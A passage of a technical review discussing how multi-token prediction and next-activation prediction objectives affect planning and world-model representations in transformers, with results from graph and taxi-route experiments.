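*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a circuit that works backwards from the goal, and argues that models can learn it through multi-token prediction but not through next-token prediction. Frydenlund's results suggest that whether next-token prediction fails here depends on how researchers set up the task.

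The benefits for world models are less clear. Zhong and colleagues show that predicting a future shared by different histories makes the representations of those histories more similar. This helps when the histories lead to the same state, but it can also blur distinct states. In their smallest example, the only training sequences are A→C→E and B→D→E. A linear model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthens the link from A to D, which never occurs in training, because C and D both lead to E and so either one helps predict E two steps after A.

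The same thing happened on a small scale in transformers trained on street-like graphs. Predicting four tokens instead of one raised the probability of an illegal jump towards a shared future from 0.0022% to 0.0133% and lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.8% to 98.9%. To counter this, Zhong and colleagues added losses that pull each long-range prediction towards the activations the network produces when it reaches that point. With four-token prediction, these losses raised the total probability of legal moves to 99.4%, still below the 99.8% from next-token training.

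These are the results on shortest taxi routes:

| Training objective | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Rides completed with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 69.2% |
| Next 8 tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 71.6% |
| Next 8 tokens, with added losses | 0.143 | 0.285 | 73.3% |

Zhong and colleagues present this as a more balanced representation, but the clearest effect is that the model became worse at telling states apart. Judging by their error margins, the fall in distinction precision is more than three times its uncertainty, while the gains in the last row are only about twice theirs. On random graphs, too, predicting four tokens raised the similarity of activations for the same goal and position from 0.29 to 0.44, but raised it even more for the same goal and different positions, from 0.11 to 0.30.

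### Predicting the next activation vector

Teoh and colleagues propose an objective that encourages the network to represent different states differently. Alongside next-token prediction, they train a small second network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector, $h_{t+1}$, from the current vector $h_t$ and the next token.

If the training sequences are ACA and BCB, next-token training alone allows identical vectors after A and B, because C follows both. The vectors after AC and BC must differ, because different tokens follow them. The second network predicts these later vectors from only the earlier vector and the token C, so it can predict both correctly only if the vectors after A and B also differ.

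Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, each vector contains everything in the history that helps predict the rest of the sequence. They also report more compact representations and better planning than with next-token training. But the guarantee covers only what helps predict the training sequences. If every ride in the data follows a shortest path, even a perfect summary of a ride need not include where a taxi could go after a wrong turn.
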